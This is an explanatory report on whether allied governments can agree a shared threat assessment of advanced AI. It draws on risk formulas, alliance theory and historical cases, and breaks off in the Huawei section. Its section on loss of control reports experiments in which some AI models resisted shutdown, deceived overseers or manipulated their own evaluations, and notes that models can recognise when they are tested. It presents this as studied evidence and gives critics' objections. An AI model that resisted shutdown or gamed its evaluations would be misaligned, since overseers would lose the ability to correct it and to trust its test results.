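# Can allied governments agree on the threat from advanced AI?

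## What is a shared threat assessment?

A threat assessment is a government's reasoned judgement of what could harm it, who or what would cause the harm, how likely it is and how soon. The assessment is shared when several governments reach or endorse it together. Allies, meaning states with a formal commitment to defend one another, have long tried to do this for armies and missiles. Advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also called frontier AI) is a newer and harder subject, because allied governments fear different things from it and some are much better able than others to examine the models.

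Two events in June 2026 show the difficulty. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

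Ten days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) published the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The leaders of six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership, warned that AI was transforming cyber risk in a matter of months. They named no model, though CyberScoop, a trade news outlet, connected the warning to systems such as Fable 5. Agencies of all five governments thus described a danger in the same words, shortly after one of those governments had cut off access to leading AI systems without exempting citizens of the other four.

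### Threat, risk, vulnerability and exposure

Officials use these words loosely. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has pointed out that US agencies share no common language for risk, and that even the Department of Defense has no formally recognised lexicon for it. The Department of Homeland Security does have a lexicon, which defines a risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, which depends on the likelihood of an event and its consequences (DHS, 2010). It defines a threat as a person, group, action or event that could do harm, and a vulnerability as a feature that leaves a target open to attack or susceptible to a hazard. If a criminal gang wants to extort money from hospitals, the gang is the threat, an unpatched server is the vulnerability and the cancelled operations are the consequence.

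The term "exposure" comes from disaster planning. *Exposure* (2017), an entry in the official terminology of the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), applies it to people, buildings and other assets in hazard-prone areas. Between allies, the term has to cover more than geography, so a country's exposure here means how much it stands to lose from a given danger through its networks, industries, location or dependence on others. Two allies can agree entirely about a hacking gang and still care about it to different degrees if one of them runs all its hospitals on the same software.

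The usual way to combine these terms appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report on AI and global security:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat = intent × capability

Analysts often read the terms as probabilities. DHS treats threat as the chance that an adversary attempts an attack, and vulnerability as the chance that the attack succeeds if attempted. In the department's example, the chance of an attempt is 5 per cent, the guards fail 10 per cent of the time and the security equipment fails 30 per cent of the time. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15 per cent.

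This method suits hostile states. Their capabilities leave traces, such as budgets, military units and captured tools, and analysts can infer their intent from doctrine and past conduct. Allies can pool those observations, and many of their disagreements are then about which numbers to put into the same formula. Because the formula multiplies capability by hostile intent, it also excludes powerful states that have no hostile intent. Britain, for example, does not list American nuclear weapons as a threat.

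A committee of the US National Academies, in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), judged the framework suitable in principle for breaking risk into parts. The Federation of American Scientists more cautiously treats it as a heuristic, partly because attackers adapt. DHS calls this threat shifting. For example, if one government building is protected by barriers, an attacker may target the building next door instead. Similarly, if one ally improves its defences, hackers may turn to another ally's networks.

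The formula works less well when nobody directs the danger. The DHS lexicon distinguishes threats from hazards by saying that a threat is directed at something, yet its definition of threat also includes natural events. For floods and earthquakes, the department drops intent and capability and uses only the likelihood of the event. Disaster planners don't include an adversary in the first place. PreventionWeb's *Exposure* treats risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

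An AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it fits neither version. Analysts have no adversary whose intent they can study, unless the system itself has something like intent, which many researchers dispute. They also lack the long record of past events that makes a flood estimate possible, and DHS cautions that past frequencies cannot give precise estimates for new or rare events. Unlike a flood, which does not react to measuring instruments, some AI models can recognise that someone is testing them.

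The Federation of American Scientists adds that threat and vulnerability may merge in this case, since weak oversight of a powerful system could be what makes it a threat. Multiplying the two as if they were independent would then give a wrong answer. Governments must then rely on subjective probability, a degree of belief based on the available evidence. Two competent governments can form very different degrees of belief from the same laboratory result, and there is little history to settle the disagreement.

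### Misuse, loss of control and dependence

A minister who speaks of "the threat from AI" may have any of three dangers in mind.

Misuse is harm by people who use an AI system for attack, crime or repression. The Five Eyes agencies described this threat in June 2026, when they wrote that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. The usual formula still applies, because a person supplies the intent and AI raises the capability, but both become harder to estimate. The possible users include terrorists, criminal groups and state contractors, and a government that acts through middlemen with commercial tools can plausibly deny its part. Outsiders also struggle to verify how good a rival's AI is. The Federation of American Scientists therefore warns that in a crisis, beliefs about capability may matter more than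 actual performance.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop or correct them. One argument for taking it seriously is that a capable system with almost any objective might resist shutdown or deceive its overseers, because doing so would help it reach that objective. In controlled experiments, some models with broad goals did resist shutdown or manipulate the conditions of their own evaluation. The federation reviewed this evidence in May 2026 and noted critics' reply that many of the experiments used artificial settings and explicit prompts that may have encouraged such behaviour. The critics argue that showing a model can act this way under special conditions is different from showing that it is likely to do so in ordinary use.

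A second argument does not assume that the AI has goals. In systems with many tightly connected components, small failures can combine and spread faster than operators can diagnose them, even when nobody is malicious or negligent. Several AI agents working in the same financial market or military network could form such a system. Officials who regard AI as a powerful but ordinary technology tend to find this argument more believable than the first, and may treat the risk as a matter of safety engineering instead of national security.

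Dependence is reliance on AI that another state can withdraw. In June 2026, a decision in Washington cut off customers in allied countries from two leading models within hours, though officials need not have meant them any harm. Anthropic understood that the officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. An order aimed at misuse thus showed other countries that they were dependent. The standard formula would score this danger at zero because there is no hostile intent.

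"Risk" is a broader term than "threat", and it better describes the danger of relying on a foreign AI model. In *Introduction. A world of risk*, an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bailes observed that analysing a danger as a risk shows how far it results from a country's own choices. Running public services on a foreign model is one such choice. For diplomatic reasons, an assessment that American officials help to write is also unlikely to warn about American decisions.

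### Existence, kind, urgency and response

With one phrase covering dangers this different, a joint signature proves little until one knows what the signatories agreed on. Four questions need separate answers:

- Existence: could advanced AI do serious harm to our countries?
- Kind: is the danger misuse, loss of control, dependence or a mixture, and who or what would cause the harm?
- Urgency: how soon could it happen, and which other dangers should wait while we deal with it?
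- Response: what should governments do about it, and who bears the cost?

In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies agreed that advanced AI posed a danger, that the danger lay in cyberattacks, and that it was months away. They advised company boards to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in, and use AI for defence. They took no position on which countries should have the most capable models, and the US government had already made its own decision about access. The signatories were also heads of technical agencies, whose agreement does not bind a cabinet.

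Two allied governments may both accept that AI could do them grave harm, while one is worried about foreign hackers and the other about a system that escapes its operators' control. Or both may fear hackers but disagree about whether to spend this year's money on defending against them. Governments that disagree about the kind of danger may still adopt the same measure. For example, better monitoring of a power grid's computers helps against both a foreign intelligence service and a malfunctioning AI agent.

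### Which groupings are alliances

What governments can agree on depends partly on the body in which they meet. In *International Security Institutions*, the political scientist John Duffield describes the core of an alliance as a rule that members must assist any member that a non-member attacks. NATO has such a rule, and the United States has comparable treaty commitments with Japan, South Korea and Australia. The European Union does much more than defence, but its treaty includes a mutual assistance clause for a member that suffers armed aggression.

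The Five Eyes, Pax Silica and the G7 group of large industrial democracies have no such rule. (Washington launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains AI depends on.) Lawyers and journalists often call the Five Eyes an alliance, as the law firm news site Alston Privacy did in June 2026, but the agencies wrote of a partnership. The defence commitments among the five countries come from other treaties. Britain, Canada and the United States belong to NATO, and Australia has a treaty with the United States. New Zealand signed the same treaty, but the United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986 in a dispute over nuclear ships.

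| Body | Commitment to mutual defence | What its members can produce together |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | Yes, Article 5 of the 1949 treaty | Intelligence assessments, summit communiqués |
| US treaties with Japan (1960), South Korea (1953) and Australia (1951) | Yes | Intelligence exchanges, joint statements by ministers |
| European Union | Mutual assistance clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union | Threat analyses, binding law, evaluations of AI models by its AI Office |
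| Five Eyes | None as a group | Shared intelligence, joint technical guidance |
| G7 | None | Communiqués, voluntary codes |
| Pax Silica | None | Declarations and projects on supply chains |

These products supply different parts of an assessment. A technical test measures capability. Testers give a model a task under fixed conditions and record what it does. Much of this testing happens at national AI security institutes, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reported that AISI and the US government took part in attempts to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. An intelligence estimate adds judgements about intent and likelihood, typically in graded words such as "unlikely" or "almost certain", and governments keep much of it secret. A communiqué is a public text that every participating government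 has negotiated. It can record agreement that a danger exists, but diplomats often word it loosely enough that each government can read its own concern into it.

An alliance's mutual assistance rule covers only some of the dangers from AI. Wallander and Keohane (1999), in *Risk, threat, and security institutions*, distinguish alliances, which states form against specific outside threats, from institutions that manage more diffuse risks through consultation and openness. (They use "risk" as an alternative to "threat", whereas DHS treats threat as one component of risk.) An AI-assisted cyberattack by a hostile state fits the alliance model, and NATO's members have accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5. Loss of control over an AI system might involve no attacker. If a member depends on AI supplied by another state, the state that withdraws it may also be a member.

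Wallander and Keohane describe hybrids, alliances that guard against outside threats and also handle mistrust among their own members. One of their examples is the alliance between the United States and Japan, which by the 1990s increasingly also guarded against the risk that economic quarrels would disrupt the security partnership. They suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that hybrids adapt to new dangers more easily than alliances with a single purpose.

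## How do allies come to see the same threat?

Allies have to notice a new danger before their alliance can adapt to it, and they seldom notice it at the same time. Political scientists have studied why for decades. Stephen Walt asked what makes one state look threatening to another, Robert Jervis studied how officials interpret evidence, and Glenn Snyder examined what allies fear from each other. All three had rival states in mind, so their theories fit some of the dangers from AI much better than others.

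### Power, distance and intentions

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will ally against the strongest state. A competing idea, bandwagoning, predicts that they are more likely to join it. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, argued that both look too narrowly at power. In his balance-of-threat theory, states ally against whichever state threatens them most, and four things make a state threatening:

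- aggregate power, meaning its total resources
- proximity
- offensive capability
- aggressive intentions, as others perceive them

In the early Cold War, Western Europe allied with the stronger power. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 per cent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent. If power alone had mattered, Western Europe should have allied with Moscow. According to Walt's theory, it sided with Washington because the Soviet Union was closer and seemed more aggressive.

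Walt tested the theory on the alliance choices of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. In 1946, for example, Iran's prime minister expelled the pro-Soviet Tudeh party from his cabinet, although Washington had offered little more than cautious advice when he asked for help. Walt concluded that Iran was reacting to the Soviet danger more than to American promises. Other accounts give more credit to the US ambassador, who was privately urging the Iranians to resist.

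When a hostile state uses AI, the theory predicts fairly clearly that allies will worry most about countries with strong models, a record of hacking and openly hostile aims, and that they will agree most easily when the same country threatens all of them. The theory also explains why America's lead in AI has not driven its allies towards China. They have mostly trusted American intentions, and if that trust faded, the same lead would start to look dangerous.

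The theory's claim about distance is weakest when the weapon is software. An army loses strength as it moves away from home, but a hacking tool works as well against Lisbon as against Tallinn. Geography still matters somewhat, because a neighbour can combine a cyberattack with sabotage or troops, and because chip factories and data centres are in particular places. But because distance matters less, allies should find it easier to agree about hackers than about tanks. The June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes, whose members lie on opposite sides of the world, fits this prediction. It is weak evidence, though, because the countries also share intelligence, which could explain their agreement.

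Loss of control over AI is a bigger problem for Walt's theory. Analysts would have to rank AI systems mainly by their capabilities because there is no adversary whose intentions they could assess. That is close to judging threats by power alone, an approach Walt rejected. The most capable systems also mostly belong to companies in the country that protects the other allies.

Walt's theory also takes perceived intentions as given. It mostly explains what governments do once they see a state as aggressive, not why one government sees it that way when its ally does not.

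### Beliefs and remembered history

The first hypothesis in Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) is that officials fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in their beliefs. Jervis cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed participants some playing cards with the wrong colours, such as red spades. They took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first. After identifying one correctly, they spotted others much faster.

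Jervis thought this habit could be rational, because no theory fits every fact and an official who changed position with every report would be of little use. In his view, Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain both interpreted German actions in the 1930s through their existing beliefs about the Nazis. Churchill was right, but he was not noticeably more open-minded than Chamberlain. Still, Jervis believed that officials more often hold on to a view for too long than give it up too easily.

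An official may also lack a concept for what is happening, doubt that the concept describes anything real, or not think that it applies to the present case. With loss of control over AI, for example, one ministry may never have considered that an AI system might resist shutdown, another may regard the idea as science fiction, and a third may think it possible in future systems but not in today's. All three would leave loss of control off this year's list of threats, but they would need different evidence to change their minds. Showing that the danger is possible in principle would not change the third ministry's position, because it already agrees.

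Many of these concepts come from history. According to Jervis, an event shapes later judgements more strongly if it was recent, had serious consequences for the country and involved the decision-maker personally. Norway stayed out of the First World War and expected to stay out of the Second, but Germany invaded it in 1940, which is partly why it later joined NATO. The allies do not yet all share a memory of an AI disaster, so officials draw on other experiences. Someone who handled a major cyberattack may think of AI as a better hacking tool, while someone who worked in aviation safety may look for design faults.

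Training has a similar effect. In one experiment Jervis described, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. In another, business executives who analysed the same company data gave answers that strongly reflected their own departments. By the same reasoning, two intelligence services in different countries may agree more easily about AI than an intelligence service and an industry ministry in the same country.

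Shared wording can hide such differences. Shortly before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, Washington warned the army commander in Hawaii to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but the commander thought it meant sabotage. Allies who sign a statement about "AI risk" could misunderstand each other in the same way. Jervis also noticed that governments that suddenly discover an important common interest tend to overestimate how much else they share.

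His work also suggests that a sceptical government may ignore years of steady improvement in AI models and then change its mind after one sudden jump. Contradictory evidence is less likely to change officials' minds when it arrives in small pieces, because they can explain away each piece separately.

The evidence for this comes from psychology experiments and diplomatic history. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis tested his ideas against nineteenth- and twentieth-century European history. He was mostly explaining how states misread other states, and some of his hypotheses don't carry over to AI. For instance, he thought officials tend to see other governments as more hostile than they are, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent error would be for a technology. He also cautioned against applying findings about individuals to organisations without great care.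 It is also easier to identify afterwards which analogy misled a minister than to predict which one a minister will use.

### Illustration: one test result, two conclusions

Prior beliefs can divide allies even if both of them reason perfectly. In this invented example, two governments want to know whether a new AI model could help criminals shut down a power grid. The first puts the chance at 5 per cent and the second at 30 per cent. They then run a joint test, and the result is four times as likely if the model has this ability as if it does not. Statisticians call that number, 4, the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

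New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The first ally starts with odds of 5 to 95, which become 20 to 95, a probability of 20/115, or about 17 per cent. The second starts with odds of 30 to 70, which become 120 to 70, a probability of 120/190, or about 63 per cent. The first government still thinks the danger unlikely, while the second now thinks it more likely than not.

The gap between them has grown from 25 to 46 percentage points, although they saw the same evidence and agreed on what it was worth. More tests with the same result would eventually bring them together:

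| Number of such results | First ally | Second ally | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30% | 25 |
| 1 | 17% | 63% | 46 |
| 2 | 46% | 87% | 42 |
| 3 | 77% | 96% | 19 |

The table assumes that the tests are independent. Three reports that rely on the same laboratory run should count roughly as one. Jervis similarly warned that many events give officials' beliefs less independent support than the officials suppose.

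It also assumes that both allies judge the evidence equally strong. If the first ally did not fully trust the test and used a likelihood ratio of 2, its estimate would rise only to about 10 per cent.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Governments sometimes endorse a threat assessment for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes the choice every ally faces between supporting its partner and holding back. An ally that holds back risks abandonment, meaning that its partner may not help when needed, while one that gives full support risks entrapment in a quarrel it doesn't share. Firmness that reassures a partner may also provoke the opponent.

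Snyder's argument implies that a government afraid of abandonment will tend to repeat its protector's description of the threat, whatever its own analysts think. A government afraid of entrapment will prefer milder language, because once it admits a grave danger, its partners can ask what it plans to do about it. If Washington drafted a statement that named Chinese AI as the main danger, some allies might sign to please it, and others might object because they expected demands for trade restrictions. The signatures would be poor evidence of what each government believed.

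Both fears were visible in 2026. In *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack*, the polling analyst Dina Smeltz listed American demands for Greenland and threats to annex Canada among the causes of strain. She also mentioned American resentment that European allies, whom nobody had consulted, had stayed out of the US-Israeli war in Iran. At that year's summit in Ankara, NATO members nevertheless restated their commitment to mutual defence.

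Rubin (2026) used Snyder's idea to argue that an ally may rightly refuse to help if it reasonably believes that entrapment is likely and imminent, and if it cannot reduce the danger by telling its partner about its concerns. On this view, what a government has said about a threat could later help determine what it owes its allies, so governments have another reason to choose their words carefully.

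Snyder thought the dilemma was more severe in a world of several great powers, such as Europe before 1914, than in the Cold War contest between two. He blamed NATO's persistent quarrels partly on the weakness of the dilemma, since allies who feel sure of each other are freer to argue. If the contest over AI remains mainly between the United States and China, his theory implies open disagreement among America's allies, but only while they feel confident of American protection. The events of 2026 have weakened that confidence.

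Snyder's theory applies less well to an AI accident, because an accident is not a conflict that allies could join. The theory also treats abandonment mainly as failing to support an ally in a conflict. Its categories have to be broadened somewhat to cover what happened in June 2026, when the United States cut off its allies' access to two leading AI models while its defence treaties stayed in force.

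### Illustration: one probability, two decisions

Cost can divide governments that agree entirely about the danger. In a second invented example, two allies both see a 20 per cent chance of an AI-assisted attack that would cause each of them a loss of 100 units. Each ally's expected loss is 0.2 × 100, or 20. A countermeasure would prevent the whole loss, but it would cost the first ally 10 and the second 30, perhaps because the second has more old equipment to replace.

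A government that compares expected costs will act if

probability × loss > cost of the countermeasure

The first ally acts because the expected loss of 20 is more than the 10 it would pay to act. The second would have to pay 30, so it does not act, and would do so only if it put the probability above 30 per cent. Neither has made a mistake, although a government that especially fears disasters might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid one.

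The second government has accepted a one-in-five chance of serious harm and decided not to prevent it, which is hard to explain to voters or to an ally. It would be more comfortable reporting a probability of 5 per cent. The expected loss would then be only 5, so even the first ally's cheaper measure would look like a waste of money, and a disagreement about cost would look like a disagreement about the threat.

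Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people reach a conclusion because it is convenient. Officials who look for flaws in every alarming report and accept the reassuring ones may sincerely come to believe the lower figure. The first ally has the opposite temptation, since it can persuade its partner to act only by pushing the estimate above 30 per cent. A threat can even be useful to those who face it. Walt quoted a French director of the World Bank who said early in the Cold War that the "Communist danger" was doing Europe a service by bringing American help.

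Jervis doubted that wishful thinking was as common as people assume, because expectations seem to prevail over desires when the two conflict. He suggested one warning sign, which is that a person holds several logically unconnected beliefs that all support the same policy. For example, Americans who favoured a ban on nuclear tests tended to think both that fallout was very harmful and that further tests would yield little useful technology. Their opponents tended to reject both claims. A government would show a similar pattern if it claimed that the risk from AI is tiny, that safety rules would ruin industry and that those rules would be useless anyway. It could still be right on every point, as Jervis stressed about his own examples.

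As a precaution, each government can record its probability estimate before anyone discusses who will pay. Jervis similarly advised officials to decide in advance what evidence would count for and against their views. In the example, the second government could then admit that it objects to the price. It would change its decision if its partner contributed more than 10. More intelligence would not change the decision if the government's estimate stayed at 20 per cent.

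### What 98 interviews found

The best recent evidence about threat perception among allies concerns conventional defence. The political scientist Jason Davidson (2025), in *What Explains the Transatlantic Rift*, an article for the Atlantic Council, argued that differing threats and levels of threat perception explain the major defence decisions of six leading NATO members. He drew on 98 interviews with current and former policymakers for a book, *NATO After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, which combines the interviews with public statements and policies. In mid-2025 he described the six countries' positions as follows:

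| Country | Greatest threat | Defence decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Russia | Raising spending from 4.1 to 4.7 per cent of GDP |
| Germany | Russia | Changed its constitution to allow more borrowing for defence |
| United Kingdom | Russia | Planning 2.6 per cent of GDP by 2028, up from 2.3 |
| France | Russia | At 2.1 per cent, with no new national target |
| Italy | Instability in the wider Mediterranean | Announced 2 per cent, up from 1.5, without allocating new money |
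| United States | China | Pressing Europeans to take over more of their own defence |

Italy comes closest to disagreeing with its allies about the kind of threat they face. Davidson told the New York Times that Italians worry about maritime trade and unauthorised immigration, according to the University of Mary Washington, where he teaches. Armed forces are not the main answer to either problem. Poland, Germany, Britain and France all name Russia as a threat but differ in how urgently they respond. Walt would predict Poland's high defence spending, given how close it is to Russia.

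Other parts of the evidence fit Snyder better. In Davidson's Atlantic Council article, Poland pushes its allies to spend more to keep Washington committed to Europe, and Germany spends more partly because it worries the United States might leave. Britain needs American help with its nuclear submarines and has moved closer to Washington. These governments are reacting to the possible loss of an ally as well as to Russia.

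The study covers six of NATO's 32 members, which Davidson chose for their influence. Small countries such as Estonia may form their views differently. Researchers also have difficulty separating causes from justifications in interviews. Italy has a long Mediterranean coast but also a large public debt, and an official who cannot find money for tanks has a motive to say that Italy does not need them. To rule this out, a researcher would need to know what officials believed before they learned the cost.

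Timing is a further problem, because opinions about the United States changed quickly after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. *Elite perceptions of the US' commitment to NATO* (Davidson 2026) used 92 interviews from 2023 and 2024 with policymakers and analysts from the same number of leading allies. Only about half were worried about America's future commitment, some because Trump might be re-elected and others because they expected the rise of China to draw the United States away from Europe. Davidson sorted the answers by five worldviews. People who followed the same public events reached different conclusions depending on how they thought politics worked, much as Jervis would have expected.

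### Does AI make allied decisions harder?

AI may also affect how allies make decisions together. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2020) argued that it could strain alliances by leaving less time for debate, exposing differences in how much allies trust the technology, and helping adversaries spread mistrust. He wrote mainly about military operations and presented the article as a framework for future testing. Parts of it can now be tested, though only roughly.

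Lin-Greenberg described a crisis in which an AI system detects that a rival is about to move its missile launchers out of their bases. Allies may then have to agree on a response before the launchers disperse. But he also described how NATO coped with similar time pressure. Before 1978, analysts believed that the Soviet Union and its allies needed 30 days to prepare an attack, which left NATO a week to decide. They then cut the estimate to 14 days, which left four days. NATO responded by giving its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures, improving its communications and holding more exercises.

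Allies can therefore save time by settling some decisions in advance, provided that they already agree on what would count as an attack, and with AI they may not. Lin-Greenberg asked how allies should respond if a rival blamed a strike on a faulty algorithm. But AI could also speed up the allies' own work. *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cited a 2024 video in which NATO called AI fundamental to "precise and timely decision-making". The video was promotional, so it is mainly evidence of what NATO hopes for.

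The evidence on trust is thinner. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cited, 13 per cent of respondents in Japan and 17 per cent in South Korea trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. Within NATO, the figures ranged from 21 per cent in Canada to 43 per cent in Turkey. The respondents were members of the public, surveyed years before today's AI models existed, and their answers may be a poor guide to how much a general would trust a particular system after testing it. Lin-Greenberg listed decision-makers' trust in AI among the questions for later research.

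He also expected adversaries to use deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) to make allies doubt each other. Tomáš Valášek (2017), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Disrupt Alliances*, had earlier imagined a fake video of an allied leader criticising a war, released just as enemy troops advanced. The idea is plausible, and even a short-lived fake could make an alliance lose valuable hours. But in the quarrels over Greenland, Canada and Iran, allies lost confidence because of what American leaders really said and did, so better detection software would not have helped.

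Lin-Greenberg's points about evidence and ability bear more directly on shared threat assessments. To protect their sources, allies usually exchange finished intelligence reports that leave out technical details. A government that sees only such a report cannot easily judge how strong the underlying evidence is, so it has to trust its partner's likelihood ratio. But a 1946 agreement committed Britain and the United States to share raw intercepted communications continuously, and some newer cryptographic methods let several countries compute a joint result without revealing their own data.

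Unequal ability in AI is harder to fix. Lin-Greenberg warned of a split between AI "haves" and "have-nots", and The Japan Times (2024) reported that some American allies and partners were already struggling to keep up with the technology. A government that cannot examine a model itself has to rely on someone else's account of it. Size matters, but expertise can also give an ally influence. Estonia is small and militarily weak, but its expertise in cyber defence gave it a leading role in writing NATO's cyber doctrine, and Lin-Greenberg expected skill in AI to bring a similar advantage.

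## When have allies agreed or disagreed about a threat before?

Governments had to rely on each other's accounts of the evidence long before AI. Five earlier cases show how that went: Western trade with the Soviet bloc, Iraq's weapons, Huawei's telecoms equipment, the warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine, and the European Union's threat analysis of 2020. These cases probably make allies look more divided than they usually are, because quiet agreement rarely leaves behind the inquiries and declassified papers that quarrels do.

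### CoCom and the Soviet gas pipeline

Early in the Cold War, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) without a treaty. Its members kept common lists of goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's request for an exception.

CoCom's members rarely doubted that Soviet forces threatened them, but they argued about which exports made those forces stronger, since the same computer could serve an oil company or an army. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington proposed that CoCom stop granting exceptions, but its proposal included escape clauses. One covered goods that protected Western access to vital commodities, such as a computer to regulate the flow of gas on a Soviet pipeline, according to declassified papers in the CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*.

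A larger dispute concerned a new 4,500-kilometre pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe from 1984. European governments were supporting it with cheap credit, but Washington objected. At the Ottawa summit in July 1981, American officials warned their allies about becoming dependent on trade with the East. They also believed that cheap credit freed Soviet money for weapons, according to the March 1982 newspaper report *U.S. urges harder line*.

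The Europeans did not accept that the gas was a danger. According to *Is the Soviet Gas Pipeline a Steel Noose?*, a critical paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, they thought the Soviet Union had been a far more reliable supplier than the Middle East, that Europe would gain as much as Moscow, and that closer trade would make politics more stable. The allies agreed that the Soviet Union threatened them but disagreed about whether trade with it increased or reduced the threat.

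In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from selling energy equipment to the Soviet Union. Some officials wanted to extend the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees. The State Department objected, at least for the time being, because it was still trying to persuade the allies to adopt similar measures, according to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982). That effort was going badly. NATO's members had jointly threatened economic sanctions on 11 January 1982, but by March West Germany had approved a further 1.2 billion marks in state guarantees for exports to the Soviet Union.

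In June, Reagan extended the ban to foreign affiliates of American companies and to foreign companies that used American patents or licences (Congressional Research Service, *The Soviet Pipeline Info Pack*, 1982). Britain and France responded by ordering companies on their territory to honour their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, who was otherwise very close to Reagan, criticised the extension.

Americans also disagreed among themselves. The Congressional Research Service (1982) told Congress that October that one group wanted to stop or delay the pipeline by any available means, while another regarded it as settled and wanted to make Western Europe less vulnerable to a cut-off. Helping Europe prepare for a cut-off would have required much less agreement about Soviet intentions than stopping the pipeline, but it would also have required alternatives to Soviet gas. Washington suggested American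 coal and Norwegian gas, but the United States could not produce or ship enough coal and Norway did not yet produce enough gas, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Meanwhile, American farmers kept selling grain to the Soviet Union.

Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. He announced that the allies would study East-West trade together and strengthen CoCom, although France denied being a party to the agreement. Neither side had convinced the other, and later events did not clearly favour either. Moscow kept supplying gas for the rest of the Cold War, as the Europeans had expected, but in 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia cut most of its deliveries to Europe. The two sides might have disagreed less if they had specified the period they were assessing.

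### Iraq's weapons

The governments that quarrelled over Iraq started with much the same suspicion about its weapons. In November 2002 all 15 members of the UN Security Council, including France, voted for resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. In the resolution, they called the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace.

They were partly wrong. Iraq had violated its obligations to the UN, but after the invasion of March 2003 it emerged that the country had already dismantled its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), an official British investigation led by Sir John Chilcot, examined how the mistake and the decision to invade came about.

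Hardly anyone outside Iraq had good evidence about its weapons. UN weapons inspectors had left in 1998 and did not return until November 2002, so intelligence services depended heavily on old findings, intercepted messages and defectors. They also depended on each other, so several services could seem to confirm a claim that came from one person. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans passed his reports to Washington, but the CIA could not question him until 2004, after the US government had used his story to argue for war. He admitted in 2011 that he had invented it.

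Some of the certainty came from politicians. In the foreword to a dossier published in September 2002, Prime Minister Tony Blair called Iraq a current and serious threat to Britain's national interest. Blair believed this, but the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's main intelligence assessments, thought that Iraq's capabilities and intentions mainly concerned the regional balance of power and its own internal problems, as The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq War* pointed out. In his public statement for the Iraq Inquiry, Chilcot concluded that the government had presented its judgements with a certainty that the evidence did not justify.

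The allies split openly over how urgent the threat from Iraq was. At the end of January 2003, Blair accepted an American timetable for military action by mid-March. France and Germany believed that inspections could continue, and the inspectors were reporting that Iraqi cooperation was improving, though still far from perfect. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the US administration alone determined the timing, and diplomatic options remained when the war began. The inquiry's chair, John Chilcot, also said that there was "no imminent threat" from Saddam Hussein that March, a line The Independent's *Chilcot report* highlighted as one of the most important.

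Allies who disagree about how urgent a threat is also disagree about how much more evidence to collect before acting. In Iraq, inspectors could find out whether the weapons existed if it was safe to wait a few months, but their work would delay necessary action if it wasn't. France and Germany could therefore oppose the invasion without believing that Iraq was harmless.

The allies also had different aims. President Bush had decided by the end of 2001 to seek regime change. British ministers had consistent legal advice against that aim, so they defined theirs as disarmament and tried to persuade the Americans to pursue an ultimatum through the UN. Blair saw standing by the United States as a show of solidarity and as part of Britain's long-term interest, which is close to what Snyder's theory predicts of an ally that fears abandonment. In Germany, domestic politics pushed against joining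 the war, as Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had campaigned for re-election in 2002 on a promise to stay out of it.

No new evidence led the governments to agree before the invasion. The search afterwards established what weapons Iraq had possessed, but not whether a better-founded suspicion would have justified a war. The inquiry studied decisions in London, so it reveals much less about what French and German officials privately believed.

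### Huawei and 5G

Allies also disagreed about Huawei, a Chinese company that makes mobile network equipment. They worried that the Chinese government might use the company to spy on other countries or disrupt their communications. Britain had always treated Huawei as a higher-risk supplier but thought it could manage the risk.

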